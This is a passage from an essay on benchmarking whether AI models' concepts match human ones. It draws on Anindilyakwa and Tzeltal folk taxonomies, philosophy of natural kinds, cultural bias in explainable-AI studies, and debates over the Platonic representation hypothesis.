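Accuracy would be a poor score because always answering "different" would be right about 97% of the time. Wilson and Kemp's results for a regression with no predictors imply that only about 480 of the 17,955 Anindilyakwa pairs share a name. A better score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. If adding the model raises the predicted probability of a shared name from 40% to 60% for two birds that do share one, the score improves by 0.41. If it raises that probability from 2% to 4% for two birds that don't, the score falls by only 0.02.

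An improvement might come from colour alone, which the body measurements leave out, so it would not by itself show that the model has human-like concepts. The researcher should therefore run the same test with a simple colour comparison and with an untrained network. For models trained on English captions, another useful predictor is whether two birds share an English group name, such as "kite". If adding this predictor to the regression removes the model's advantage, the model may have learned English categories rather than anything closer to Anindilyakwa ones.

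The most informative pairs are those where the folk name and the checklist disagree, such as the little eagle and the whistling kite. The researcher could list these pairs before testing any model and report their results separately. A poor result would be ambiguous, because speakers may also group birds by song or behaviour, which photographs rarely show.

### Scarce data and consent

The benchmark would be small. A test set of 38 Anindilyakwa birds would contain only about 19 pairs with a shared name, so the researcher would have to repeat the split many times. The Tlingit data have about 90 such pairs in total, too few to compare similar models reliably. Adding the four languages in Wilson and Kemp's later preprint would help, but seven languages are still a tiny sample of the world's. Large categories would also dominate the results, since a name covering 15 birds produces 105 pairs and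 a name covering two produces one. Giving each category equal weight would reduce this problem but make the results noisier.

Adding languages to a benchmark means working with speakers for long periods, often elders whose knowledge younger people may not share. WordNet costs almost nothing to use and covers thousands of categories, so it will remain the practical choice for many tests, such as checking a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for feature absorption. The expense of fieldwork is easier to justify when researchers want to claim that a model's concepts are human-like.

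Communities may also object to having their taxonomies used as benchmarks. People who taught an anthropologist their bird names decades ago could not have agreed to have those names used to test AI models. The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, published in 2019, call for communities to benefit from data about them and to have authority over its use. The names of common birds may raise few concerns, but the same field notes can include medicinal or ritual knowledge. Even if the notes are public, a community may not accept a new use of them, particularly a commercial one.

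Publishing the answers would make consent hard to withdraw, because developers could copy them into training data. It would also weaken the benchmark, since a model might have memorised the names. A community, or an organisation it chose, could reduce both problems by keeping part of the data private and scoring models on request. This would make the test harder for outside researchers to check, and someone would have to pay the community for the work.

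## Does any classification deserve to be called ground truth?

A benchmark of Anindilyakwa bird names would take its correct answers from speakers of the language, whereas many existing tests take theirs from WordNet or from biologists. Machine-learning researchers call such answers "ground truth". A phylogeny has a good claim to that name when the question is which species share the most recent ancestor, because ancestry is a fact about the past. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether any classification is correct regardless of the question being asked, and AI researchers have recently joined the debate.

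### Tennis balls and unripe oranges

Natural kinds are groups that exist in the world whether or not anyone has a word for them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts them with arbitrary groups such as things that are round and green, which include Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. Nothing else follows from being round and green. But if you know that something is a dog, you can predict what it eats, what sounds it makes and roughly how long it will live.

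Realists such as W. V. Quine and Richard Boyd explain the difference by saying that good categories track real similarities. In Boyd's version, the members of a kind share a loose cluster of properties that some causal mechanism tends to keep together. No single property is essential, so a three-legged dog that can't bark is still a dog. Quine expected science to replace some of the categories that served our ancestors.

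The best argument for scoring models against science is that biologists look for the mechanisms behind clusters of shared traits. Common descent is an especially powerful mechanism. If you know that whales are mammals, you can infer that they breathe air, suckle their young and have DNA more like a bat's than a salmon's. On this view, a model that groups bats with birds is wrong, no matter how many communities do the same.

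In *Indigenous and Scientific Kinds*, the philosopher David Ludwig uses the bat example against this argument. Bats and birds share much more than flight. They typically have light bones, a fast metabolism, similar predators and a diet of fruit or insects, and they spread seeds. These similarities even have a common cause, since flight places similar demands on any body. The Itza' category *ch'iich'*, which contains birds and bats, therefore supports many inferences of its own.

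A realist can reply that "mammal" supports more inferences than *ch'iich'* does. It probably does, but someone who wants to know how a forest regrows may need the inferences that *ch'iich'* supports. In *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, Chakravartty (2022) notes that many philosophers now define kinds partly by how well they support the inferences people want to make. Chakravartty considers this defensible but argues that it fits conventionalism, the view that kinds depend on human choices, rather than traditional realism. This definition also leaves open whose inferences should count when scoring a model.

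### Is an onion a lily?

John Dupré accepts that categories can track real similarities but denies that only one set of categories does, a view he calls promiscuous realism. He writes that there is "no God-given, unique way to classify" the products of evolution, and that the best way depends on the purpose and on the organisms (quoted by the philosopher Robert Wilson, 1996).

One of Dupré's examples is the onion. Botanists used to put onions and garlic in the lily family, but no cook would call an onion a lily, and cooks need to distinguish onions from garlic. Both classifications track real differences, the botanist's in flowers and the cook's in flavour. Botanists have since moved onions to another family, but this gave cooks no reason to change their own categories.

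Dupré has also questioned whether scientists discovered that whales aren't fish. Because "fish" is not a clade, biologists who classify by descent can hardly have discovered its boundary. They did discover that whales are mammals, but that rules out calling them fish only if the two categories can't overlap.

Biologists don't have a single standard even for species. A definition based on interbreeding doesn't work for organisms that reproduce asexually, and definitions based on ancestry or ecological role can lead to different boundaries between species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* says that species once seemed the best examples of natural kinds, but that counting them as kinds is now somewhat controversial.

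Wilson replies that biologists might combine these definitions into one integrated conception of species. Dupré (1996), in *Promiscuous Realism*, concedes that this could happen but thinks the evidence against it is stronger than Wilson allows. Until then, he argues, the overlapping categories of ordinary language remain relevant to what kinds there are. Wilson's solution would help a researcher test whether a model can tell species apart. It wouldn't settle whether the model should group bats with birds or with mice, because that depends on much broader groups than species.

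### Jaguars and small brown mushrooms

Conventionalists go further than Dupré. Ludwig quotes Philip Kitcher, who writes that the purposes by which we judge our concepts "are set, not by nature, but by us". If so, people with different purposes should often have different categories. Ludwig objects that their categories agree too often for purposes alone to explain them. In 1966, for instance, Jared Diamond reported that 85% of 110 bird categories used by the Fore of Papua New Guinea corresponded exactly to scientific ones.

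Overlapping interests could explain some of this agreement, so Ludwig imagines a classification meant only to keep people safe. It records how likely an animal is to attack and what to do if you meet it. A zoologist's classification uses anatomy and genes. Both classifications would still pick out jaguars, because the properties they use tend to occur together. Ludwig borrows an explanation from Matthew Slater, who compares such properties to a clique of five friends. If you see three of them at the mall, the other two are probably there too.

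Some cliques of properties occur together reliably only in one area. Tzeltal speakers in the highlands of Chiapas, Mexico, use the name *tsa' wakax* for small, brownish, inedible, thin-stalked mushrooms that grow in grassland between June and October. Suppose that 95% of small brown grassland mushrooms near one village are inedible, but only 60% of those worldwide are. The category would then be a good guide to edibility for the villagers but a poor one for a mycologist who works on several continents.

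Other Tzeltal categories differ from scientific ones for different reasons. *K'aan chay* covers chanterelles, milk caps and hedgehog mushrooms, which mycologists separate. *Bol lu'* covers inedible, poisonous and unknown mushrooms, which have little in common except that people should not eat them. How well the two systems match overall depends heavily on the organisms. Ludwig reports that 61% of Tzeltal folk generics for plants correspond to scientific species. For animals, the share that corresponds to a single scientific group ranges from 44% to 92%, depending on the method.

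For Ludwig, agreement requires properties that cluster across many environments and matter to people with different aims. Jaguars meet both conditions. A group made up of birds and bats may meet the first, but zoologists don't consider their similarities important for taxonomy. For benchmark designers, this means that a model that fails to separate jaguars from other animals has probably missed something real, while one that groups bats with birds may only have given more weight to other properties.

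Ludwig and El-Hani (2020), in *Philosophy of Ethnobiology*, call the general pattern "partial overlaps". They argue that the overlaps make collaboration between scientists and Indigenous experts possible, but that both sides need to keep its limits in mind. One difficulty is that science can remain the standard even when Indigenous experts are right. In southern India, Irula experts recognised eight kinds of a grass where botanists recognised seven, and DNA analysis later showed that the eighth was a separate species. Ludwig, in *Overlapping Ontologies and Indigenous Knowledge*, reports a common complaint that such projects recognise Indigenous knowledge only when Western scientists find it useful. A benchmark that accepted folk categories only when they matched scientific ones would deserve the same complaint.

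Ludwig (2017), in *Letting go of "Natural Kind"*, concludes that philosophers would learn nothing by deciding which folk categories count as natural kinds. *Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds* (2019) defends the term, and holds that a classification of natural kinds must serve a purpose and depend on something in the subject matter beyond the interests of whoever made it. These conditions are useful for choosing a reference taxonomy even if one drops the term "natural kind". The four humours of ancient medicine had a purpose but didn't achieve it, because bodies don't work the way the theory described.

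### Interpretable to whom?

Some AI researchers start from the person who will use an explanation. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) defines the task as learning representations that let a machine communicate with "a specific human stakeholder". A doctor may need the term "intraepithelial" to understand a diagnosis, while the patient would find it meaningless.

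This makes a standard list of labelled concepts inadequate, because the user may not know a label or may use it differently. Marconato and colleagues also warn about concept leakage, in which information about one concept gets into the part of a model that should represent another. A "wings" feature might also carry information about colour. It could match people's labels for wings very accurately and still mislead a user trying to predict what the model would do with a bird of another colour.

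An explanation can suit its audience and still be false. If a model separates bats from mammals, a biologist might find it natural to hear that the model recognised a bat as a mammal, but that would misdescribe what the model did. An explanation can only succeed if it fits the user's vocabulary, but whether it is true depends on the model. Researchers also can't afford to collect a separate set of concepts from every user. Testing groups of users is more realistic, provided that the groups are varied.

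So far they haven't been. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2024) reviewed 206 studies, published between January 2012 and July 2022, that tested AI explanations on people. They compared each study's sample with its conclusions. In the table, "Western" means Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, which have about 12% of the world's population.

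| What Peters and Carman found | Studies |
|---|---|
| No sign of awareness that culture might limit the results | 193 of 206 (93.7%) |
| No information on participants' country or region | 99 of 206 (48.1%) |
| Only Western participants, where the study gave this information | 87 of 107 (81.3%) |
| Conclusions about users or people in general, among the same studies | 75 of 107 (70.1%) |
| Only Western participants, among studies with general conclusions | 63 of 75 (84%) |

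Studies with broader conclusions did not have significantly more diverse samples. Of the 34 literature reviews that Peters and Carman examined, 28 did not mention that people from different cultures might need different things from an explanation, and 32 did not comment on the mainly Western samples.

Peters and Carman suspect that the bias affects the explanations themselves. Psychologists have found that Americans tend to explain behaviour by what is going on inside a person, while people in countries such as India and China more often cite roles and circumstances. An American might say that a nurse helped a patient because she is kind, while someone in India might say she did it because it is her job. Of the 206 studies, 183 focused on explanations based on a model's internal workings, and only seven considered explanations based on things like social rules or context.

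None of the studies compared how people from different cultures respond to the two kinds of explanation, so the review shows a gap in the evidence rather than a proven failure. It also used a strict test, counting a study's conclusions as general if the study made even one unqualified claim such as "users prefer X". The review doesn't cover taxonomies, but researchers could overgeneralize there in the same way, by testing a "bird" feature only on Americans and reporting that people understand it.

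### One person is enough

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. On this view, "smartphone" became a human concept only recently. The definition suits Freiesleben's purpose of separating human concepts from patterns that help a model but that nobody uses, such as a fine texture typical of sweaters.

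By this definition, *ch'iich'*, *bol lu'* and the clade that contains lungfish, salmon and humans are all human concepts. So is "lettuce wreckers", if a gardener uses it for slugs, hail and cats and can explain it to someone else. Showing that a model has human concepts would then be little evidence that it resembles people in general. A model might group whales with fish as some communities do, group bats with mice as biology students do, and separate cassowaries from birds as the Kalam do. Each classification would be human, although perhaps no person has ever held all three.

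A stricter definition could require that most people in a named group use the concept. That would make the claim more informative, but the researcher would have to choose the group.

Freiesleben sets a much stricter standard for saying that a model represents a concept. The relevant part of the model must respond to examples of the concept, and removing or changing that part must change how the model uses the concept. He argues that Network Dissection fell short of both requirements. The method counted a unit as a match if the area that activated it and the area people had labelled overlapped by 4% of their combined area, and even the best examples reached only about 30%. In one network, 37 units matched "airplane". When researchers removed units in a follow-up study, accuracy on the affected class fell by only about 8% on average.

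A researcher could show rigorously that a model uses a category and still learn little from calling the category human. Reporting that the model groups bats with birds, as Itza' elders do, is more useful because other people can check the claim.

### New words for models' concepts

If a feature matches no familiar category, researchers could give it a new name. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that they should do this routinely, because people and machines divide up the world differently even where they seem to agree. When researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that it may differ from what people mean by sentiment. For a feature that responds to sparrows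 and ducks but not to owls, "bird_M" would be a safer name than "bird".

Their best evidence that people can learn machine concepts comes from chess. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar strategic ideas from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, and taught them to four grandmasters who had all won world titles. People can also use new words to teach concepts to a model. Hewitt and colleagues taught a language model new words for the length and variety of its answers by training only the words' representations, which left the rest of the model unchanged.

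Hewitt and colleagues prefer new words to longer descriptions because long descriptions are hard to combine, whereas short words combine easily, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". But a new word doesn't explain anything by itself. Researchers still have to find out what bird_M responds to and how the model uses it, and someone without that information would learn more from "birds except owls".

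Human vocabulary is also much larger than English vocabulary. Anindilyakwa speakers, for example, would not need a new word for a feature that matched *wurrajija*. Hewitt and colleagues themselves cite Dutch and Korean words that English lacks. Before deciding that a concept belongs only to machines, researchers should check whether another language has a word for it. By Freiesleben's definition, a machine concept becomes human as soon as one grandmaster can use and explain it.

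### Will capable models agree anyway?

The choice of classification would matter less if all capable models organised the world in the same way. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text or images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, and found that stronger language models had representations more similar to those of image models.

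Their main measure, mutual nearest neighbours, used 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, it finds the ten closest pictures in an image model and the ten captions closest to its own caption in a language model, then counts how many picture-caption pairs appear in both lists. Two matches out of ten give a score of 0.2, and chance would give about 0.01.

Later work gives the hypothesis some support. In 2025 Schnaus and colleagues matched images to text without learning from paired examples, although Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the image sets were limited. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the hypothesis to people by treating images, text and brain activity as different views of one reality. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) also accepts that models converge, but finds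 that how much they converge depends on the picture. Its measure of how much image models agree about a single picture can be used to choose pictures on which image and language models agree more strongly or more weakly.

Other researchers have found problems with the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some similarity scores rise with a model's size even when there is nothing to find. Wider models have more numbers per item, which raises the score expected by chance, and deeper models have more layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that these no longer belonged to the pictures, recalculated the score many times, and took the level τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceeded. The calibrated score is:

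(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

A raw score s of 0.30 becomes a calibrated score of only 0.07 if τ is 0.25. Across 204 pairs of image and language models, calibrating a common measure of overall similarity cut the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with image models from 0.86 to 0.45. When agreement was measured by mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart those things are.

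*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement goes beyond close neighbours: models also increasingly share the links in a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects every item. But the trend weakened as the researchers required the lengths of the shared links to match more closely. Most scores against taxonomies use representational similarity analysis, which compares distances, so they rely on the kind of agreement with less evidence of convergence.

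Koepke and colleagues doubt that image and language models converge even on which items are neighbours. When they increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score for ten neighbours between image and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept scores of at least 0.35 on the larger collections. With so many pictures, an image model may match a car to others in the same pose, and a language model may match its caption to others about the same make. Agreement held steady only when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, to 1% of all items. This suggests that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

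*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models with random settings were more alike than trained ones, at 0.864 against 0.612, so some of the similarity probably comes from how engineers build the models rather than from what they learn about the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that matching patterns may be spurious unless researchers also show how a model uses them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests that the conflicting results partly reflect different criteria for similarity, and that the best way to describe what two models share is to list the criteria they meet.

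The choice of classification still matters on the evidence so far. On ImageNet, Koepke and colleagues averaged the pictures in each class and found that distances between classes in image and language models correlated at 0.79. That is strong agreement, but if the image model correlated at 0.4 with some taxonomy of the same classes, the language model's correlation with that taxonomy could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.88, by the formula for two classifications. Even perfect agreement between models would not show whether they agree with people, or with which people.

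### One mushroom app, three tests

Many of these arguments suggest that a classification is right or wrong for a particular purpose. This idea works well when applied to an imaginary app that identifies mushrooms from photographs in highland Chiapas.

Suppose the app has to explain to a Tzeltal-speaking forager why she should leave a mushroom alone. "It is *bol lu'*" would probably be clearer than a Latin name. But *bol lu'* includes unknown mushrooms as well as poisonous ones, so she couldn't tell from this explanation whether the app had recognised a dangerous species or had failed to recognise the mushroom. The developers can use her purpose to choose which vocabulary to start from, but they would still have to check that the explanation is true of the app, for example by testing whether it helps her predict the app's answers to new photographs.

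A mycologist testing the app's biological knowledge would expect it to separate the chanterelles, milk caps and hedgehog mushrooms in *k'aan chay*. Failing to do so would be an error, even though Tzeltal has a category that includes all three. But biology covers more than ancestry. *Tsa' wakax* might be more useful than any scientific group for answering a question about what grows in local pastures in July, just as an ecologist studying how seeds spread might want to group bats with birds. "Biological knowledge" is therefore too broad a purpose to determine one classification, although each narrower question has right and wrong answers.

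Unlike the mycologist, a psychologist using the app as a model of how Tzeltal speakers think would want it to treat the mushrooms in *k'aan chay* as one kind, and would count it as an error if the app divided them into the correct scientific groups. The ground truth for the psychologist is a set of facts about people, including any mistakes they make. Researchers can get those facts wrong, as Medin and Atran nearly did when they asked the Itza' which animals were "similar".

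The same app could pass the mycologist's test and fail the psychologist's without contradiction. Choosing a classification by its purpose works less well for a general-purpose assistant, whose developers can't know whether the next user will be a forager, a mycologist or a psychologist. No single classification would suit all three, so a fair test would check whether the assistant can tell from the conversation which classification the user needs. If someone has already eaten the mushroom, a doctor needs to know the species, so answering "*bol lu'*" would be dangerous.
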